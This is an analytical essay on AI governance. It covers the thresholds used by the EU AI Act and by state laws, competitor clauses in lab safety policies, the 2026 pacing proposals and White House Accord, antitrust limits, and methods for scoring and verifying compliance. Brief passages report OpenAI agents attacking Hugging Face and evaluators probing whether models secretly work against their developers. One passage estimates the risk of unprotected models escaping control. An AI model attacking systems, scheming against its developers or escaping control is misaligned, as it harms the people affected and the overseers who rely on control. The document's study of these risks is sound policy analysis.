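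Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues studied unequal players more directly in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011). They divided 240 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Each group had to raise €120 over ten rounds, or its members faced a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left. In the unequal groups, three members had €40 and three had €28 after the first three rounds. Some groups could also announce non-binding pledges.

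| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 reached the target | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each version had only ten groups, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Still, in the unequal groups that succeeded, the richer members tended to signal early that they would pay more.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) reported less encouraging results in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. In their experiment, groups set a target, then members made individual pledges and contributed money. When members reviewed one another's pledges or contributions, they announced higher targets and pledges, but their contributions hardly changed.

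The results partly conflict. Tavoni and colleagues found more success when players could make pledges, while Barrett and Dannenberg found that reviewing pledges added little. Both could be true, since the first experiment compared pledges with no pledges and the second compared reviewed pledges with unreviewed ones. The apparent advantage of a uniform commitment is also in tension with the finding that richer players had to give more. A treaty might accommodate both findings by combining one training limit for everyone with separate payments from richer states. None of the experiments involved governments, and players couldn't gain a permanent advantage over one another by cheating.

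Voters may not want their governments to match other countries' conduct. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) surveyed citizens of the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for restraining fossil fuel use only if other countries did so too. Many more people supported economic sanctions or public shaming against polluting countries, especially those breaking a treaty.

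This seems to contradict Morrow's evidence that reciprocity restrains armies, but the duties differ. Burning more coal doesn't protect a country from a polluting neighbour, so respondents may have thought their country had a duty to limit its own pollution whatever others did. They might take the same view of safety testing. A training limit is closer to disarmament, because a rival that breaks it could gain power over the countries that comply, and voters might be much less willing for their country to keep complying alone.

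## Dividing duties among competing labs

Rival labs have much the same reasons as rival states to make their promises conditional, since a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some labs earn tens of billions of dollars a year, while others have a few dozen staff and publish their models for anyone to copy, so a drafter has to decide which labs a rule covers before comparing their duties.

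### Four ways to select labs

Lawmakers and companies have used training compute, revenue, a model's capability and the lab's own signature.

An agreement can assign duties to labs according to their training compute, their revenue, the capability of their models, or whether they have signed. Compute is the easiest criterion to apply, because a lab knows roughly how many operations (FLOP) a training run will take before starting it, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Revenue shows which labs can afford auditors and lawyers, but nothing about their models. Capability is the criterion most closely tied to danger, but it is unknown until someone, usually the lab, has tested the model. Assigning duties by signature covers only the labs that are willing to sign.

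| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | The same two figures |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models | Much the same as California's |
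| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315, another transparency bill, along with the California and New York measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

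The European compute threshold is ten times lower than the American one and has no revenue test. It is also less rigid, because a company can argue that its model is safe enough to escape the stricter duties, and the Commission can impose them on a smaller model based on its capabilities or number of users. In California, a lab that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has only basic duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing some information about each new model.

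SB 53 obliges a large lab to follow its own safety framework, but the lab writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. A lab can also write one framework for the law and another for the public. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Dropping a promise from the main policy would therefore not necessarily breach the law.

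Anthropic proposed a third set of thresholds in 2026. According to The Decoder, the proposed federal law would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The table applies the rules to four invented labs that sell in Europe and California and earn all their revenue from AI.

| Lab | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue | EU's stricter duties | California | Anthropic's proposal |
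|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | All duties | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors | 3 × 10^26 | $100 million | Yes | Basic duties | Only if it spends over $1 billion on research |
| Mid-sized company | 2 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Yes | None | Yes |
| Small lab that publishes its models | 4 × 10^24 | $50 million | Only if the Commission designates its model | None | No |

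California's rule is weakest for start-ups with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the basic duties. Anthropic's test of research spending would close most of that gap.

### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

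The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. When the European Commission published its list in August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese lab was on the list.

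Refusing to sign doesn't release a lab from the AI Act. Meta must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. A refusal therefore does much less damage than it would under a purely voluntary agreement, where a lab that doesn't sign has promised nothing.

### Whether to spare small labs

The argument for sparing small labs some duties rests mostly on fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a lab with revenue of $500 million spends 1% of it on them, while a lab with $10 million spends half. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect companies such as Anthropic from new competitors, and that models anyone can download may be those companies' most serious long-term competition. A lab with a financial interest in the size threshold for these duties is not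 a neutral adviser on where to set it.

A small lab's model can be as dangerous as a large lab's. Compute thresholds also become less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate that MIRI's draft treaty cites, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both the European and American thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP but performed about as well as leading American models from earlier that year. To deal with this, Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on capability instead of compute.

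Open-weight labs, which publish their models' weights, are the hardest case. Users can remove a published model's safeguards, and the lab can't recall the copies. A rule that applies only once a lab is rich may take effect too late, after the weights are already public.

Exempting small labs from only the expensive duties would make more sense. An agreement could use the compute threshold to identify labs near the frontier, and require all of them to report incidents and to test for a short list of dangerous capabilities before publishing weights. If the tests found one, the heavier duties would apply however much the lab earned, and public money could pay for the evaluators.

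### Clauses about competitors

A lab's own safety policy can also be conditional. The best-known examples differ in what triggers the conditional clause and what the lab may then do.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same level without equivalent ones, provided that the company acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

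Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) gave competitors a much larger role. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. That appendix remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, but Anthropic had strengthened outside checks in the meantime. Since April, the trust that oversees the company has had the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

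If labs promise to pause only when they are ahead, two labs that are level may both continue, even if each would stop if the other did, and a lab that is behind never has to pause. A promise to pause if rivals do applies whatever a lab's position in the race. In Version 3.0, Anthropic makes the first kind of promise, which gives rivals little reason to pause because their restraint doesn't trigger Anthropic's.

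OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer, and says only that the company's adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

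#### Whether such clauses make promises more credible

A lab that promises to stop even if its rivals continue may not mean it, and other labs may not believe it. Anthropic kept a largely unconditional promise until keeping it looked expensive, then rewrote it. A lab might at least keep a conditional promise under pressure. Such a promise can also discourage carelessness, because a lab has less reason to cut safeguards to win customers if it expects its rivals to cut theirs too.

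If labs promise to keep a safeguard unless another lab drops it, the least careful lab can set the standard for all of them. Suppose five labs make this promise, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping the safeguard when no other lab has dropped it. The chance that all five keep it is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. With ten labs, it is 0.35. Each lab also decides for itself whether a rival has dropped the safeguard, often without seeing the rival's internal safeguards.

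In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic's change broke its commitments, and that some now regard all labs' safety promises as worthless. The second conclusion seems too strong, since labs still publish risk assessments they could have kept private. But the episode does show that the conditions in a promise matter less than who can rewrite it.

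The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause also works better for some harms than others. If a rival has already published an unprotected model that could help someone build a weapon, a second, equally helpful model adds little risk, because the same attackers can use the first. The risk of losing control, however, grows with each unprotected model. If each has an independent 2% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, one model carries a 2% risk, two carry almost 4%, and five carry $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$. The fifth model adds nearly as much risk as the first, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax safeguards against loss of control.

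A drafter who accepts a competitor clause should restrict it to misuse, require an outsider to confirm that the rival's model is comparable, and have the old safeguards return automatically after a fixed period.

### The attempt to get labs to match each other in 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, several labs tried to tighten their promises together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his essay linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter with the same aim. He proposed three steps:

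- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab gives an outside team continuing access like an employee's, so that it can check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents and study training as it happens.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

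Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed pacing but said companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow research. Withholding capabilities from the public is a much weaker limit, since some of the worst accidents have happened during internal testing.

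Letting evaluators in was a sensible first step, because a lab can do it without giving up its lead and it makes later promises easier to believe. In the terms used for states, Anthropic made an unconditional promise about inspection and left the more demanding promise, slowing down, for an agreement with others.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks and to meetings on common standards.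 CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for some of these commitments.

| Promise in the Accord | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour and stop it from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
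| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | The companies "will aim" for a first review by 31 January 2027 |
| Regular meetings on standards and best practice | None reported |

The Accord is stricter than the companies' own policies in that the companies made four promises that apply whether or not the law requires them, with no exception if a rival is careless. But it is also much easier to satisfy. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could choose a friendly auditor, give it narrow access and still comply. The Accord also does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so it adopts a weaker version of Amodei's first step and only the standards from his second.

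The text does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) states that the administration's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October.

### Which promises the labs had carried out by early December

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. SecureBio, another evaluator, is also involved.

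Financial ties complicate the evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government funds should eventually replace these payments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. More than 100 researchers signed a letter saying evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier labs and no payment that depends on their findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds that the evaluators lack uniform rules to rely on when dealing with a much more powerful company.

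OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. The details come from the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed.
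- **Transluce** will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful and the evaluators are capable, but they fall short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and the company limits which staff they may talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the arrangement as a retreat. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their view.

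OpenAI presents the projects as fulfilling the Accord, which is plausible. The same conduct can therefore comply with the weaker, joint promise but fall short of the stronger one OpenAI made alone. In his later post on Amodei's second essay, thezvi argues that Anthropic isn't giving full employee-like access either, because both companies want to protect trade secrets.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moves from appeals to proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Under that limit, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). Regulators could also block a model that passed certain capability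 thresholds without matching safeguards. Some members of Congress consider this too little and want to ban superintelligence.

Anthropic has begun to apply a milder version to itself. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and set an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for research on the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also says that it moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and security.

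| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: employee-like access for outside evaluators | Begun in October; how complete the access is remains in dispute |
| OpenAI: the same access | Not carried out; narrower, temporary projects are under way |
| Accord: outside auditors and internal teams at all six companies | Not yet due |
| Accord: board committees | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: delay its next model | Under way, by its own account |
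| Limits on the pace of progress shared by several labs | No agreement |

The delay is the only entry that clearly involves a lab slowing down, but it is hard to judge how much the lab slowed. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started, and a lab that wanted credit for restraint could announce an unrealistic schedule and then postpone it. Embedded evaluators could settle this if they had access to the company's plans from before the announcement.

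### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law makes it risky for competing labs to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. An agreement among labs to delay their next models could closely resemble such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

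A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust liability if they agree to pace their work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap, unsafe work. The justices held that a profession can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful. The labs' argument for pacing is similar enough that it could fail for the same reason.

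There is good reason to be suspicious when competing labs meet to discuss safety standards, because they could agree on a low standard so that none has to spend more than the others. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler made a similar agreement not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the technology was available. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for it.

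How much legal risk a promise carries depends on its form:

- **Acting alone** is safest. Anthropic's six-week delay needed no agreement with anyone.
- **Common testing standards** are usually defensible if they are open to all companies and don't fix prices, quantities or release dates.
- **Lobbying together for a law** generally has legal protection, even if the law would reduce competition.
- **Public offers to slow down if a rival does** are riskier. The Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted, including one that a company made on an earnings call in 2004.
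- **A private agreement on when to train or release models** carries the most risk.

Conditional promises therefore carry a legal risk for labs that they don't carry for states. The more precisely a lab says what it wants from a competitor in return for slowing down, the more its promise resembles an illegal offer.

Trump's signature on the Accord doesn't exempt labs from antitrust law; only Congress can do that. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. One existing route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used it in 2020 for medical supplies. It is uncertain whether an agreement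 to slow AI development would qualify, and an administration that opposes slowing down is unlikely to try.

A statutory limit would be cleaner than an agreement among competitors, because each lab would be obeying the law. It would also bind labs that refused to cooperate. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei gives that reason for calling regulation of all American frontier labs the most effective method of pacing.

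### Where Chinese labs stand

No Chinese lab has signed the White House Accord, which was a domestic event, and Amodei's second step would exclude them by design. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants tighter controls on chips and measures to stop foreign companies from training on American models' output. From a Chinese lab's position, this is a plan for American companies to slow down safely while keeping China behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Global Times is a state newspaper, and Chinese labs may see their own interests differently.

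The Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the first 16 companies to accept the Seoul AI safety commitments in 2024, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments on testing, security and transparency. American and Chinese labs have therefore accepted broadly similar duties on paper, but mostly in separate agreements, so if one group breaks its commitments, the other can't claim that a promise made to it was broken.

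The simplest common promise would cover testing or incident reports, which don't require a lab to fall behind its competitors. A promise to match each other's pace would be much harder to make. If American labs waited 90 days after each of two generations of models, and the wait stopped all their progress, they would lose about six months of the seven-month lead that Finke estimates. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait, and Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less new work to copy.

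## Checking and scoring compliance

Labs or states that agree to test their models or slow down need a way to tell whether the others have complied. So far, outsiders have judged labs mainly by what the labs publish. Governments could ask for more, such as inspections or monitoring equipment in each other's data centres. The scoring method is the same in both cases.

### A procedure for scoring a promise

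1. **Split the promise into claims that evidence could refute.** No evidence could refute "we take security seriously", but an access log could refute "fewer than fifty employees can copy the model's weights".
2. **Choose the evidence for each claim**, and decide how to treat silence. A company that publishes nothing may have broken its promise or may simply be discreet.
3. **Fix the scoring rule before looking at the evidence.** The rule should say which claims are essential, how much each counts, and what date applies.
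4. **Score.** At least two people should do this separately and report how often they disagreed.
5. **Ask what the party would have done anyway.** Without this step, the score measures compliance but not effectiveness.

Many safety promises give outsiders nothing to check. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information about threats and vulnerabilities. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the announcement did not identify the companies or the kinds of incident.

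The index shows why the scoring rule matters. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, choosing their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether its staff endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute had organised. An F on this scale doesn't mean that a company broke a promise, though these choices are defensible for a general judgment of safety.

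### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company got a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole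 team settled their disagreements.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic 24 (80%), Google 23 (77%) and Microsoft 22 (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, nine other companies scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple scored 13%. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got most of their points automatically |
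| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | All 16 got a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
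| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give the last industry average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The difference of six percentage points comes from one company, Palantir, which their text lists among the companies with no points but their results table credits with all three.

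The choice of weights can change the ranking. Google scores higher than Microsoft (77% to 73%) if every indicator counts equally, but lower (72% to 74%) if every commitment counts equally.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people awarding points at random about half the time would agree on about half the scores, so 76% is weaker agreement than it sounds. Since the scorers disagreed on roughly seven indicators per company, OpenAI's lead of one indicator over Anthropic means very little.

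#### What public evidence can and can't show

A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company also has good reason not to describe its defences against spies.

Scoring from public evidence can also overrate a company. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for sharing information, partly because it had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. Yet when the Future of Life Institute surveyed OpenAI for its 2026 index, the company reported no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Both findings can be true, because a company that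 lets a government test its models may still have no duty to tell it about incidents.

The commitments' scope is another problem. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Inflection, one of the original seven, scored 37%, but it arguably never released a model that the text covered.

The study provides little evidence on whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of that group's higher score measures $b$, what the companies would have done anyway. The study has no scores from before July 2023, which would have helped to settle this.

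### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because the companies promised a specific document by a set date. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces their pledge to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main duties. Each company must assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. It also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risk below the threshold. But companies may let their approaches "evolve" as long as they publish their reasons.

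Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, and Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The table below combines METR's lists with the companies' publication dates.

| When the company published a framework | Companies |
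|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Early February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft; xAI in draft |
| After the deadline | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

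Ten of the 20 companies had therefore published a framework by the deadline, or 11 counting xAI's draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) put the total at 12 in December 2025, which appears to be the latest full count. The Future of Life Institute has since examined seven of the signatories, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline.

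#### Disputed cases

xAI's draft covered only future models. The company promised a final version within three months and took six. Whether it met the deadline depends on whether a draft is a framework.

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes IBM's document as a summary of its existing AI governance, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's as a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. Counting both as compliant would raise the total from 12 to 14. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts both as failures, so it finds that eight of 20 companies did not honour the commitment.

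The companies score much worse under a stricter standard. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported soon after the deadline that most of the original 16 companies had failed to meet some part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something.

Having a framework is also weak evidence that the framework is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

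#### Did the promise cause the frameworks?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so the duty to publish one required nothing new of them. Magic published its policy in July 2024, before the British government added the later signatories to its list.

The timing is some evidence that the promise affected other companies. Six published in the days before the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Some might have published later anyway, since customers and regulators were asking similar questions. From August 2025, the effect of the commitments is harder to separate from that of the EU's rules and, later, California's.

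### Scoring the promise to halt

A good worked example is the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, a company's promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't control.

One claim is that the company has published a rule under which it would halt, and a second is that it would obey that rule. Evidence can refute the first claim today, but it can refute the second only when a model crosses a threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The example therefore scores only the first claim.

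METR read the 12 frameworks available in December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

The strict reading of the rule requires a company to have conditions on both development and deployment, and a company with no framework fails. The lenient reading requires only one of the two and scores only companies that have a framework. "Not to develop or deploy" most naturally rules out both, so the strict reading is closer to the text. A scorer could defend the lenient reading by arguing that companies far from any dangerous threshold have little to gain from a rule on development.

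Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have both the deployment condition and the development condition. Naver, Amazon and xAI have only the deployment condition, Magic and Nvidia have only the development condition, and Cohere has neither.

| | Share of all 20 signatories | Share of the 12 with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 6 (30%) | 6 (50%) |
| At least one condition | 11 (55%) | 11 (92%) |

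The same documents thus support a compliance rate of 30% or 92%, depending on the scoring rule. A company association would probably quote 92% and a campaign group 30%, so a drafter should choose the rule before anyone knows the result.

The score also goes out of date quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. If none of the four still had an adequate rule, only G42 and Microsoft would pass the strict test, or 10% of the signatories. The true figure may be higher, because a weakened rule may still be adequate. The companies could also argue that they complied with the Seoul text by publishing their reasons for the change. If they are right, the text allows a signatory to drop its promise to halt as long as it publishes its reasons.

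In 2023, before the Seoul commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI had both already published rules on halting. At most four of the six strict passes can therefore be due to the commitments.

### What governments can verify

Governments could obtain evidence about each other's labs that companies would never publish. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, starts much as the procedure above does, by turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods in earlier reports fit fairly naturally under these headings.

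| Approach | Typical methods | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors, auditors, interviews, whistleblowers | Whether a state passed a testing law and a lab followed its procedures | What a computer is actually doing |
| Proof-based | Tamper-evident records, cryptographic proofs | Whether a declared computation ran as the lab described it | Computations that the lab never declared |
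| Infrastructure-based | Secure chips, monitoring devices, power meters | How many chips a site has and roughly how hard they are working | The purpose of the work, and chips at hidden sites |

#### Oversight

People can check most government duties, such as setting up an inspectorate or passing on an incident report. They are much less able to check limits on training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

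An employee who blows the whistle may be the only person who can reveal a secret site. A lab's own reports are the weakest form of oversight. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) accepts that governments require such reports but says they do not replace outside checks.

#### Proof

Cryptography lets a lab prove something about a model without handing it over. Suppose a lab declares a training run below the agreed limit. One way to check it would work like this:

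1. During training, the lab saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but the lab can't alter the copy later without changing it.
2. After training, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. A secure facility that both governments trust repeats the training for those intervals, using the lab's data and code.
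4. The facility reports only whether its results match the fingerprints closely enough.

If the lab falsified a share $f$ of the intervals and the facility repeats $k$ intervals, the chance of missing every false one is about $(1-f)^k$. With 5% falsified and 60 repeated, the chance is $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$. If the run had 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 would take only 0.6% of the original computing.

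The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that confidential computing can already support such claims for low-sensitivity work at a limited scale. This feature of recent Nvidia chips shields data while the chip works on it. The idea of verifying such claims also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tamper-evident records that aren't held by the developer alone.

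The proof covers only the run that the lab declared. A lab with a second, secret cluster could pass every check.

#### Infrastructure

Governments can count and monitor chips more easily than data or algorithms. Satellites and records of electricity use can reveal large data centres without the help of the state that hosts them. Inside a declared site, devices attached to the chips could record how much the chips compute and how they communicate.

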